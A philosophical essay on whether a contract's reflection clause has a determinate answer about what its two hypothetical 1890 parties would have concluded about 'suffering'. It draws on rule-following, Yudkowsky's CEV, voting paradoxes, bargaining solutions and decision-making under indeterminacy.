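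One answer appeals to her dispositions. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57, she would have said 125. But some numbers are so long that she would die before anyone finished reading them to her, so her dispositions don't cover them. We might ask instead what she would have said with a bigger brain and a longer life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke replied that we have no idea, because the bigger brain might drive her insane or she might start following a rule like quus. He called the outcome "obviously indeterminate". We could stipulate that the bigger brain would let her carry out her intentions for "plus", but that assumes she had a definite intention, which is what her dispositions were supposed to explain.

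The same two problems arise for Hesketh. If we specify only that she has a much larger mind, we can't tell what she would conclude about the mat. If we add that she would faithfully apply what she meant by "suffering", we assume that what she meant already covers the mat or excludes it.

Kripke thought "a little experimentation" would show that nobody can describe the ideal conditions without circularity, but Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, points out that he didn't prove this. Guardo still rejects the appeal to ideal conditions, on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes Jared Warren's attempt to avoid the circularity. Warren considers what a speaker is stably disposed to say in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and not, for example, drunk or exhausted. Critics doubt that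 this rules out every rival to addition. Warren's conditions also don't favor one order of reading, since Hesketh could follow either with a clear head.

Simon Blackburn argued that things can have dispositions nobody could test. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add the largest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion. Boghossian's reply seems right, and it is a good reason not to defer to what Hesketh would conclude with a brain the size of a galaxy. Since ordinary people can read dossiers, the reply is much less of a problem for a clause that gives her a dossier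 and ninety days.

Most of us are sure that enormous numbers have a correct sum, whatever answer someone with an enlarged brain would give. David Lewis explained this by proposing that some meanings are more natural than others. Unlike adding, "quadding" involves doing something different when the numbers get big. Since nothing in the speaker's mind corresponds to that change, she means addition. If Lewis is right, a speaker's present dispositions can help to fix what her word means in cases she has never considered.

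This might settle the question about the mat if "suffering" had one most natural meaning. But Hesketh and Dacosta applied the word to cattle and prisoners, which have nerves and also try to escape what hurts them. One natural way to extend the word is to anything that behaves like them, and another is to anything with similar nerves. Neither is an obviously artificial rule like quus, so Hesketh and Dacosta's use of the word in 1890 may not favor either.

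The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Wilson's view that what we mean by a word is settled only over time. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* similarly holds that biologists decide what counts as a horse, and that the answer isn't fixed in advance. If "suffering" works like this, later speakers could settle whether it covers the mat, but the drafters wrote a reflection clause to prevent that.

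Carlsmith makes a related point about values by comparing people with a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. We could make the robot much cleverer and check that its goal hadn't changed, but since we could read the goal directly, we wouldn't need to ask what the cleverer robot wanted. Likewise, if Hesketh had left a complete definition of suffering, the trustees could use it to check any account of her reflection, but they would hardly need such an account.

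### The procedure the parties endorsed

The trustees could look for evidence of how Hesketh and Dacosta thought people should make up their minds. If Hesketh's letters showed that she always examined an animal before listening to anyone's theory about it, the trustees would have a reason, based on her own standards, to put the chapter on behavior first.

Carlsmith's first worry is that people's views about procedure conflict, as their other views do. Hesketh may have trusted her eyes in the cattle shed and distrusted them when she was reading. To say which of these habits she would have preferred on reflection, we need to know how she would have reflected. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. He also suspects that someone's choice of procedure, like their other choices, could depend on the weather or what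 they had for breakfast.

It is also unclear why her views about procedure should overrule her views about cases. If her favorite method implied that an injured calf doesn't suffer, she would probably decide the method was flawed. And some people endorse bad procedures, such as settling their opinions early and avoiding anything that might change them.

These objections are weaker against an agreement than against a theory of value. If the parties had written that the chapter on behavior comes first, the trustees should follow that order even if it was foolish, because parties may bind themselves to an imperfect procedure. But a habit recorded in a letter is only evidence of what the parties would have wanted, not a term of the agreement, and it may support more than one answer.

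### The procedure they would have endorsed

We could avoid binding Hesketh to her mistakes by using the procedure she would have endorsed if she had been better informed and more reflective, but this is circular unless we already know how to inform her and have her reflect. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) points out that you can't find the right definition of an invented word, "flongy", by asking which one you would choose if you were flongier. He thinks you can make progress by starting with something you already understand, such as knowing more. You ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more, then how you would define it if you were wiser in that sense, and so on. But each answer depends on the one before it, so a different starting point could lead to a different definition.

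We could require only that a person who goes through a procedure ends up approving of it. Carlsmith objects that this requirement is far too easy to meet. Somebody who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Both orders of reading might meet the requirement too. If Hesketh started with behavior, she might conclude that behavior is what matters and that she was right to start there, and if she started with nerves, she might conclude the same about nerves.

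Adding checks leads to a regress. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and taking no step that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or more levels of checking, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. Any procedure he stops at could rest on a mistake that a longer one would have caught.

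A commenter on his argument suggests taking small steps, with the person approving each one before taking the next. Hesketh would readily approve of a good night's sleep and an honest summary of the biology. But the commenter admits that the method loses much of its value after a few steps, once it has fixed the most obvious problems, and that even simple steps involve value judgments. Hesketh may have had no opinion on which chapter should come first.

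### A proposal that expects divergence

Yudkowsky addresses these problems unusually openly in his proposal. He wanted a superintelligent AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI was also supposed to work out what they would want in the way they would wish, so he had to explain what happens when the answers diverge.

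He introduced three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how much the reflection could have gone different ways, whether because of chance or because nobody can predict it. Hesketh's verdict has spread if it depends on whether she happens to remember a calf. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would want a banana only if she didn't have one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the actual person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument. At a long distance, as with the galaxy-sized self, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

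If there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending and ask a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. He would let the designers try a few plausible definitions of "want" in search of a coherent answer, but they may not look for anything except coherence. The definitions in his example differ only in how far they extrapolate and which of two orders they do things in. A person he calls the Last Judge might also have to check the outcome before the AI acts on it.

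The trustees could use similar limits. If they tried forty ways of arranging the dossier, they could probably find one that produced whatever verdict they liked, and it would be misleading to present that verdict as what the parties would have concluded.

Even with these limits, Yudkowsky expects that different reasonable starting points may lead to different stable conclusions, each best by its own standards. He allows that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect which one we get, but this doesn't bother him much as long as the result is a good place to live. That seems reasonable for someone who would be happy with any of several good futures. It is less helpful to trustees who have to say what two particular people would have concluded, since one stable conclusion would protect the mat and another would let the company harvest it.

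### Perhaps the procedures agree

The trustees wouldn't need to choose a procedure if all the sensible ones led to the same verdict. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning and would disappear if people knew more and thought better. But a commenter in an online discussion titled *CEV* argues that agreement becomes harder the more we extrapolate, because people's ideas of who they would like to be are less constrained by reality than their everyday choices, and so vary more.

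None of this is strong evidence about real people, and the simulations and experiments on reflection have mixed results. But Yudkowsky's reasons for optimism seem weaker for the mat than in general. The biologists already agree about its behavior and chemistry, so better information has produced much of the agreement it can, and the trustees still disagree.

Some people think we should bet on convergence anyway. They argue that if careful reflection would lead everyone to the same place, we lose something by sticking to our present opinions. If it wouldn't, no outcome is better than any other, so we lose nothing by deferring to reflection. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, objects that this is true only of people who don't yet have firm convictions. Someone with firm convictions could give up something she thinks is worth fighting for and get a fairly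 arbitrary result in return. He suggests such a person can use a conservative procedure, which fills in the unsettled parts of her view and protects the rest.

Gloor's objection is convincing, and drafters could easily act on it. If Hesketh and Dacosta were certain that cattle suffer, they should have written that into the agreement and left only the unclear cases to reflection. They had nothing to gain by risking the protection of cattle on what much-altered versions of themselves might think.

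Another reply is that partial agreement may be enough. Carlsmith's possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would want to eat as many bricks as they could. He adds that philosophers can be too fussy about vagueness. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, similarly has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone might wish not to be turned into paperclips.

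So a reflection clause can be useful even if no single procedure is best. Any plausible version of Hesketh would protect an injured calf. But if plausible versions of her disagree about the mat, anyone who tolerates the vagueness has to accept that the clause doesn't settle the question.

### Choosing instead of discovering

Carlsmith himself responds that at some point a person has to choose. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. On this view, idealized selves are advisers, and a person decides how far to listen to each.

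Carlsmith admits he doesn't have a full account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. He thinks it differs from picking one of two identical items, because you aren't indifferent between the options. That seems plausible for a living person. If Hesketh were alive and learned that the two orders of reading led her to opposite verdicts, she could consider both, talk to Dacosta and commit herself to one. She would then have settled what she meant by "suffering", even if nothing had settled it before.

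She died without doing this. If the answer depended on her decision, there is no decision for the trustees to find. They could ask what she would have chosen if she had faced the choice, but that is another counterfactual about her reflection, with the same problems as the first. They could also make the commitment themselves, but that would express their values instead of hers.

The parties' commitments can still guide the trustees on whatever the parties did choose. By signing, the parties committed themselves to informed reflection rather than a fixed definition or later usage. If they also specified a dossier or a time period, the trustees should follow those terms because the parties chose them, even if the terms are not ideal. The parties could also have authorized the trustees to choose the remaining details, such as the reading order. The trustees' choice would then have the parties'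 authority, but until they made it there would still have been no fact about which order was right.

If the parties left no such authority, the trustees can at least choose fairly. Yudkowsky asks what you would advise programmers whose values you detest, given that they won't put you in charge. You would have to recommend a general policy that you would be willing to follow yourself. Similarly, the trustees and the harvesting company could agree on how to arrange the dossier before either side had any idea which verdict it favored.

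The trustees could also prefer conclusions close to what Hesketh actually thought. Yudkowsky thinks that a person trying to help a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because we are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. The trustees can imagine explaining each step to Hesketh and leave out any that she would probably have rejected. But she can't correct them if they are wrong, and another group of trustees, just as fair and careful, could arrange the chapters the other way.

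## Do several parties have one conclusion they would have reached together?

Most of the difficulties so far would have arisen even if Hesketh had owned the whole island. But the clause defers to what she and Dacosta would have concluded together. Even if the trustees knew exactly what each would have thought alone, they might still not know what the two would have concluded together.

Part of the trouble is grammatical. "Hesketh and Dacosta sneezed" means that each of them sneezed, while "Hesketh and Dacosta carried the piano upstairs" usually means that they carried it together. "Hesketh and Dacosta would have concluded that the mat suffers" could mean that each would have reached this conclusion separately, that they would have reached it unanimously after reflecting together, or that they would have negotiated a definition that covers the mat, much as they presumably negotiated the reserve's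 boundary.

### Reflecting apart and reflecting together

Suppose Hesketh would have concluded that the mat suffers if she had reflected, and the same is true of Dacosta. It doesn't follow that both would have concluded this if both had reflected.

In the closest worlds where Hesketh reflects, Dacosta may be busy at the prison. Hesketh notices that the mat pulls away from a blade as a calf would, and concludes that it suffers. In the closest worlds where Dacosta reflects, Hesketh may be out with her cattle. Dacosta reaches the same conclusion because the mat behaves differently for days after an injury, as a frightened prisoner would. If they reflect together in the farmhouse, Dacosta points out that unconscious patients pull away from a needle, and Hesketh points out that a hedge grows differently for months after someone cuts it. Each gives up the reason that would have been convincing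 in private, and both conclude that the mat doesn't suffer.

All of this is consistent on both Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's. The trustees can combine two consequents by agglomeration only if the antecedents are the same, and here one antecedent is about Hesketh and the other is about Dacosta. Adding the other person's reflection to each antecedent would make them the same, but antecedent strengthening is invalid for counterfactuals. The inference is safe if Hesketh's reflecting would have led Dacosta to reflect too, and the reverse. But then both conditionals were already about joint reflection, and the trustees can't establish them by studying each person's papers separately.

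Sometimes each party's answer depends on the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose what to hunt. If both hunt stag, each gets 3. Anyone who hunts hare gets 2, and anyone who hunts stag alone gets 1. Each hunter does best by matching the other, so the game has two stable outcomes, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Hesketh and Dacosta would be in a similar position if both were wavering and each would have gone along with the other's decision. We could know that each would have matched the other's answer, whether yes or no, and still not know which answer they would have given.

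The philosopher Brian Skyrms argues that hunters who play repeatedly can learn to hunt stag. But the clause has Hesketh and Dacosta reflect only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks why we should prefer one stable outcome to another merely because a history of interactions produced it.

A drafter could avoid these problems by having the parties reflect separately. But then they couldn't correct each other's mistakes, as they did over the needle and the hedge, and there would be no single conclusion if their answers differed.

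### Three owners and a vote

If the parties would have disagreed, a vote might settle the matter. Two people who disagree can only tie, so suppose that a third owner, Ferreira, had also signed. After reflection, the three are left with three definitions of suffering:

- *x*: a state that a creature acts to escape
- *y*: an unpleasant state of a creature with nerves
- *z*: a state whose effects on behavior last for days

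Hesketh ranks the three definitions *x*, *y*, *z*. Dacosta ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and Ferreira ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Each ranking is consistent, but one majority prefers *x* to *y*, another prefers *y* to *z*, and a third prefers *z* to *x*, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the owners vote on one pair and then put the winner against the remaining definition, the order of the votes determines the result.

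| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if everyone votes sincerely | Result if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* against *y* | *z* | *z* | *y* |
| *y* against *z* | *x* | *x* | *z* |
| *z* against *x* | *y* | *y* | *x* |

The last column matters because fully informed voters would know one another's rankings. When *x* comes last, for example, Dacosta can see that *y* would win the first vote and then lose to *x*, Dacosta's least favorite. Dacosta would do better to vote for *z*, which can beat *x*. Looking ahead changes every result, but each agenda still has a different winner.

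The owners could avoid the cycle by voting on whether to protect the mat instead of on definitions, since a majority vote between two options can't cycle. Definitions *x* and *z* cover the mat and *y* doesn't, so if each owner follows their favorite definition, they vote two to one to protect it. Yet if the same owners voted sincerely on definitions, with *y* last, they would adopt *y* and leave the mat unprotected. The trustees would have to know the order of the votes and whether the clause calls for a verdict or a definition.

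No other way to combine the rankings is obviously better, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Arrow's theorem and related results give reason to doubt that any one method is uniquely rational.

### Two solutions to one negotiation

Perhaps the parties would have bargained instead. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed a theory of what two bargainers should expect to get, assuming they are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully aware of each other's preferences. A reflection clause imagines people quite like these, so if bargaining theory gives a unique answer anywhere, it should do so here.

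The theory represents each possible outcome by a pair of payoffs, numbers that measure how much each person values it. Suppose Hesketh and Dacosta each get 0 if they fail to agree. This pair, (0, 0), is the disagreement point. Hesketh's favorite definition is worth 10 to her and 0 to Dacosta, or (10, 0). Another is worth (0, 10), and a compromise is worth (5, 10). They can also draw lots between definitions, so the feasible payoffs fill the area bounded by these four points.

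*H* is Hesketh's payoff and *D* is Dacosta's. The agreements that neither can improve on without making the other worse off lie on the line from (5, 10) to (10, 0), where *D* = 20 − 2*H*.

The Nash solution is the point where the product of the two gains is greatest. Along this line the product is

> *H* × *D* = *H*(20 − 2*H*) = 20*H* − 2*H*²

which is greatest at *H* = 5. The solution is therefore (5, 10), with a product of 50, and the owners adopt the compromise.

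*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four axioms also yields a unique solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have hoped to gain. Hesketh and Dacosta could each have hoped for 10, so *H* must equal *D*. Substituting into *D* = 20 − 2*H* gives 3*H* = 20, and the solution is (6⅔, 6⅔). To reach it, the owners draw lots, with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of Hesketh's favorite. If the compromise covers the mat and her favorite doesn't, the mat is certain to be protected under Nash's solution but has only a two-thirds chance under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

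Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the axioms behind each solution. Both assume that the bargainers leave no mutual gain unclaimed, that a symmetrical problem has a symmetrical solution, and that changing the scale used to measure someone's payoffs makes no real difference. They differ in their fourth axiom.

Nash's fourth axiom is contraction independence, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some possible agreements disappear but the chosen one is still available, the bargainers should keep it. If the feasible area had been a larger triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 20), both solutions would have chosen the midpoint of its long side, (5, 10), because halving Dacosta's scale makes the triangle symmetrical. Removing every agreement worth more than 10 to Dacosta leaves the actual problem.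 (5, 10) is still available, so under Nash's axiom the owners should keep it. But the most Dacosta could hope for has fallen by half, and Hesketh might fairly say that this should affect the agreement.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement is individual monotonicity, which requires that you not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the most your opponent could hope for stays the same. Suppose the area is smaller at first, with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6⅔, 6⅔) and (0, 10). It is symmetrical, so both solutions choose (6⅔, 6⅔). Then someone thinks of the compromise worth (5, 10), which turns this into the actual problem. The most each side could hope for is still 10, so neither should lose, and only (6⅔, 6⅔) ensures that. Under Nash's solution, Hesketh drops from 6⅔ to 5 because the owners have more to choose from.

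Both axioms seem reasonable, and the owners couldn't learn from the biologists' dossier which to follow. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, also challenges symmetry, an axiom the two solutions share, arguing that it is a substantive constraint and doesn't follow from rationality. Kıbrıs notes that dropping symmetry from Nash's list gives a family of solutions that give the bargainers different weights. In this example, giving Hesketh twice Dacosta's weight leads to (6⅔, 6⅔), so even a trustee who accepted contraction independence could end up at the rival solution.

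A more basic objection to reading the clause as a negotiation is that people can trade concessions over what a contract will say, but not over what they believe. Dacosta's offer of a better pasture couldn't convince Hesketh that the mat suffers, and a draw would give her even less reason to believe it. "Would have concluded" therefore fits joint reflection much better than bargaining. If the drafters had written "would have agreed", negotiation would be a natural reading.

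### Power, fallbacks and vetoes

If the clause does call for a negotiation, evidence about the actual parties might narrow the range of outcomes. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, starts by observing that there is often "no joint will" for a court to reconstruct. When a contract leaves out the price, the seller would have wanted a high one and the buyer a low one. In one Ohio case, the price formula in two companies' long-term contract for shipping iron ore stopped working. The court found that any rate from $5.00 to $7.44 a ton was reasonable, and it ended up making the chief executives meet and mediate future prices.

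Ben-Shahar proposes that courts fill such gaps in favor of whichever party had more bargaining power, since that party would probably have got its way. This can give a definite answer where the symmetrical theories compete, if a court can measure power, which he admits is hard. It suits the reserve less well. If Hesketh was the stronger bargainer in 1890 because Dacosta didn't know what the land was worth, full information would have removed her advantage. It would also be strange for the meaning of "suffering" to depend on which owner had less to lose by walking away. John Rawls rejected bargaining solutions for a similar reason: rewarding people for their "threat advantage" is hardly fair.

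The original terms could help more, especially if they specify what happens when the owners can't agree. Suppose a cattle breeder's definition applies until they do, worth 5 to Hesketh and 0 to Dacosta. The disagreement point is then (5, 0), and the agreements that leave neither worse off form a triangle with corners at (5, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 10). Both solutions now give (7½, 5), where each owner gets half of what they could have gained. The dispute between the axioms no longer affects the result, but the fallback achieves this by favoring Hesketh.

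In a negotiation, requiring unanimity rules out only the agreements that one side would veto. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), every point on the line from (5, 10) to (10, 0) remains possible, because neither owner does worse there than with no agreement. Gerald Gaus similarly concludes that people who resemble real ones might agree that several social contracts are better than none and still rank them differently. With three owners, unanimity wouldn't eliminate any of the definitions, because the owners split two to one on every pair.

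The requirement has more effect if it applies to what the parties believe. If Hesketh would have firmly said yes and Dacosta would have firmly said no, it is determinately false that they would have reached either conclusion unanimously. The trustees would then have a definite answer about whether the parties would have agreed, but still no definition of the word.

A court could avoid the problem by replacing the two owners with one imaginary person. In a 2015 case on implied terms, Lord Neuberger of the UK Supreme Court said the test is how notional reasonable people in the parties' position would answer, not how the parties themselves would, according to the law firm Fenwick Elliott's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)*. American judges disagree about this. Charny contrasts Justice Traynor, who wanted all credible evidence of what the particular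 parties intended, with Judge Kozinski, who preferred standard meanings. Rawls's theory of justice goes further than either. It hides from the parties whatever would make them disagree, so that one person's choice can stand for everyone's. Gaus objects that this removes the disagreement the contract was supposed to resolve. His objection has some force for the reserve, because the drafters named Hesketh and Dacosta, not two reasonable landowners.

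### Which negotiation?

All this supports a general argument that a hypothetical agreement has no result until someone specifies both the parties and the situation in which they reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls modern social contract theory "doubly counterfactual" because it asks what people would agree to if they were surveyed, and also imagines them as better informed or more impartial than they are.

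What the parties would have agreed to also depends on which options they are asked to compare. Russell Hardin points out that Thomas Hobbes asked people to compare life under government with anarchy, and almost any government comes out better in that comparison. The same people might well disagree about whether the government should fund the arts. Similarly, if the alternative was no reserve, Hesketh and Dacosta might both have accepted a reserve that protects nerveless mats, or equally one that doesn't. The company's lawyer and the mat's defenders could therefore each choose the comparison that favors their side.

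One reply is to describe the bargaining process in enough detail to produce an answer. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, two people take turns making offers, and the first offer is accepted at once, on terms that depend on how patient each person is. As both become more patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. In Eric van Damme's model, each bargainer proposes a solution and is repeatedly limited to what that solution would give them. For a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both to propose Nash's. These results strongly support Nash's solution, but Kıbrıs also mentions a game by Hervé Moulin that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the theorist still has to say which game the parties would have played.

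A better reply is that actual history does much to determine how the parties would have negotiated. The closest possible worlds match that history as far as they can, and Hesketh and Dacosta did negotiate an agreement in 1890. If letters show that they met as equals, with Hesketh making the proposals and Dacosta free to refuse, the trustees have good reason to imagine them negotiating the definition in the same way. They don't have to consider every possible bargaining game.

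This reply is sound, but the same history may also be evidence against any joint conclusion. Ben-Shahar observes that a gap in a contract is often a sign that the parties tried to agree and couldn't. If the drafts of 1890 contain three abandoned definitions of suffering in two people's handwriting, the owners may have adopted the reflection clause to end an argument, and in the closest worlds where they reflect together they may start arguing again. If the drafts show no dispute, the owners may not have noticed that there was anything to argue about.

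## How can an agreement be applied when the answer is indeterminate?

The trustees have to act even if there is no fact about what Hesketh and Dacosta would have concluded about the mats. If the trustees do nothing, the agreement will not have affected whether the company harvests the mats. So the trustees need a rule for applying the clause when the answer is indeterminate.

Suppose the agreement and the parties' papers leave exactly 100 ways the parties could have reflected, all equally admissible. In 97 of them, the parties conclude that the mats suffer. The company also wants to collect the mats' buds, small pieces that break off and drift between pools. Buds pull away from damage, but an injury doesn't change how they behave afterwards. The parties conclude that the buds suffer in 55 of the reflections, all of them among the 97, so 55 reflections protect both, 42 only the mats, and 3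 neither. Under supervaluation, both conditionals are indeterminate.

### Acting only on unanimous reflections

The strictest rule is to act only on a conclusion that the parties reach in all 100 reflections. Nobody could then accuse the trustees of favoring one admissible reflection over another. But the rule doesn't settle what to do about either the mats or the buds, because a conclusion fails the test whether the parties reach a different one in three reflections or in 45.

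The trustees would still have to decide which side wins when there is no verdict. If the company may take any creature unless the parties would have concluded that the creature suffers, the company can take both. If the company must leave a creature alone unless the parties would have concluded that the creature doesn't suffer, the company can take neither. The rule is also easy to exploit, because the side that benefits from no verdict needs to find only one admissible reflection that breaks the unanimity.

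Unanimity is more useful for choosing between actions. J. Robert G. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, imagines that you have promised to bring something blue to a bower bird. You can bring a blue spoon or a fork on the border between blue and green. You should bring the spoon, since only it definitely keeps the promise. Similarly, if mats also grow on the island's southern shore, outside the reserve, the company can harvest them there without breaking the agreement on any of the 100 reflections. The trustees should look for an option like this first, even if they have to help with the company's extra costs.

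### Asking how likely the conclusion was

Drafters could instead replace "would have concluded" with "would probably have concluded". A probability can be determinate even when what would have happened is not. Nothing seems to settle whether an untossed fair coin would have landed heads, but its chance of landing heads if tossed is exactly one half. Suppose the agreement had required the landowners to draw one of 100 reading plans from a hat, and each plan would have led to a different one of the 100 reflections. Then there would have been a 97% chance of their concluding that the mats suffer, and a 55% chance of their concluding that the buds do.

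If the agreement protects any creature that the parties would more likely than not have judged to suffer, it protects both the mats and the buds. If it requires at least a 95% chance that the parties would have reached a particular verdict, whether for or against suffering, it protects the mats and leaves the buds undecided. Leitgeb proposed a similar threshold as part of what "would" means, but drafters can adopt one whether or not he is right.

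Without the hat, there may be no such chance. Calling the 100 reflections equally admissible means that nothing in the agreement favors one over another, not that each had a 1% chance of happening. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, raises this problem for "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy". Oswald could have missed, joined the Secret Service or never existed. Each of these possibilities might give definite chances to what happened next, but Hájek doubts that the whole miscellaneous collection does. "If Hesketh and Dacosta had been fully informed and had reflected" also covers a miscellaneous collection of possibilities. A probability clause therefore needs a specified procedure, including the odds of anything left to chance, though nobody has to carry it out.

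The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives probabilities a larger role, holding that counterfactuals have probabilities but are neither true nor false. On her view, your confidence in a counterfactual typically reflects how likely you think the consequent was, given the antecedent, at a time when the antecedent could still have come about. If you aren't sure how likely it was, Hájek suggests taking an average. Trustees who thought the chance of protecting the buds was equally likely to be 40% or 70% would use 55%.

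Later events can matter too. In an example of Edgington's, she misses a flight and says that if she had caught it, she would be halfway to Paris. A mechanic who has heard on the radio that the plane crashed tells her that she would be dead. The relevant chance has to take account of the crash, even though nobody could have predicted it when she missed the flight. If a cattle plague had struck the island during the ninety days set aside for reflection, the trustees would likewise have to allow for its effect on Hesketh.

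Hájek objects that Edgington's probabilities don't do what probabilities usually do, such as guide bets. Suppose nobody tossed a certain fair die at noon. Edgington would presumably say you should be five-sixths confident that it would have landed higher than one if tossed. But if that claim has no truth value, a bet on it could never win, and a bet that applies only if someone tosses the die is called off. Likewise, nobody could win a bet about the buds. The agreement can still set a threshold, because the threshold concerns the chance of a verdict, not the verdict itself. But if two experts estimate the chance differently, the trustees can't find out who was right by waiting.

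If there were a primitive counterfact about the verdict, as Stefánsson thinks, the chance would be a guide to it. In *No fact of the middle*, Khoo (2022) argues that there are no such facts. If there were, we couldn't know them, so we would be unsure whether regret is fitting in cases where we clearly know whether it is. If Khoo is right, trustees who act on the 97% are acting on how likely the conclusion was, rather than on a good guess about what the parties would have concluded.

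The two questions can have different legal consequences. Hájek imagines that your father takes a pill and dies. If his doctor had said he would very probably survive, you would have a much weaker lawsuit than if the doctor had said he would survive. Trustees who read "probably" into an agreement that doesn't contain the word also change its terms, though few people would object when the probability is 97%.

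### Defaults and arbiters

Drafters can also state what happens if reflection doesn't settle a question. For example, they could say that any creature whose status is indeterminate counts as suffering. This would protect both the mats and the buds, while the opposite default would let the company take both. If the agreement also used the 95% threshold, the protective default would matter only for the buds, because the mats already pass.

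A default is easy to apply, and it can reflect caution that the parties actually had. But it settles the very cases that the drafters wanted decided by reflection, and they must choose which side it favors without knowing which creatures it will apply to. It also gives that side a reason to make every question look unsettled.

An arbiter could instead treat each creature on its merits and, say, protect the mats but not the buds. But the arbiter may then be applying their own values instead of the parties'. It is also unclear what the arbiter should do if there is no right answer. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, argues that what you have most reason to do can differ from what an omniscient, rational creature with suitable interests would want you to do. If there is no verdict that the parties would have reached, even an omniscient adviser couldn't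 tell the arbiter what it was. There may still be something the arbiter has most reason to do, or the arbiter may be free to choose.

### May an arbiter simply choose?

Williams develops the case for choosing in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014). He borrows a machine called the Cabinet from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha goes in, someone called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment that costs about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, so he should invest if he is Omega and spend the money on a party if he isn't. He can't find out whether he is Omega, because there is nothing more to discover.

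Williams calls each admissible way of settling whether Alpha is Omega a sharpening. Under a rule that Brian Weatherson named Caprice, Alpha may do anything that is best on at least one sharpening, so he may either invest or refuse. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, and the chance of each choice equals the share of sharpenings on which it is best. An arbiter who applied Randomize and treated the 100 reflections as sharpenings would have a 97% chance of protecting the mats and a 55% chance of protecting the buds.

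Alpha's choice limits what he may do later. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the payment to Omega. Accepting would be best if Alpha isn't Omega. But if he invests and then accepts, he loses $50 and gains nothing, whether or not he is Omega. Williams therefore holds that Alpha should disregard any sharpening that conflicts with his earlier choices.

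An arbiter needs a similar restriction. If she made separate random choices about the mats and the buds, there would be a 1.65% chance (3% × 55%) that she would protect the buds but not the mats, a result that none of the 100 reflections supports. Under Williams's restriction, if she protects the mats, she drops the three reflections against protecting them. Of the remaining 97, 55 favor protecting the buds, so the chance that she protects them rises to about 57%. If she doesn't protect the mats, only the other three reflections remain, and none of them favors protecting the buds, so she can't protect them. The overall chance that she protects the buds is still 55% (97% × 55/97).

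In his 2017 paper, Williams defends such choices on the ground that nobody neutral could criticize them. Suppose you said something at a drunken party that was a borderline case of promising to vote for Mary, and you now prefer Fred. If you vote for Fred, anyone who blames you for breaking a promise has to assume that you made one, which is unsettled. Similarly, a court would have to take a side itself to overturn the arbiter's ruling on the buds as contrary to what the parties would have concluded. But it could remove an arbiter who owned shares in the company, because the objection to that conflict of interest doesn't depend on whether buds suffer.

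Williams admits these choices should make us uneasy. Once you have decided, you think you chose correctly, but you know the same process could easily have led you to the opposite choice. He compares the process to an unreliable coffee machine that occasionally makes great coffee. This is why you should bring the bower bird the spoon when you can, and why the arbiter should prefer the southern shore if mats grow there.

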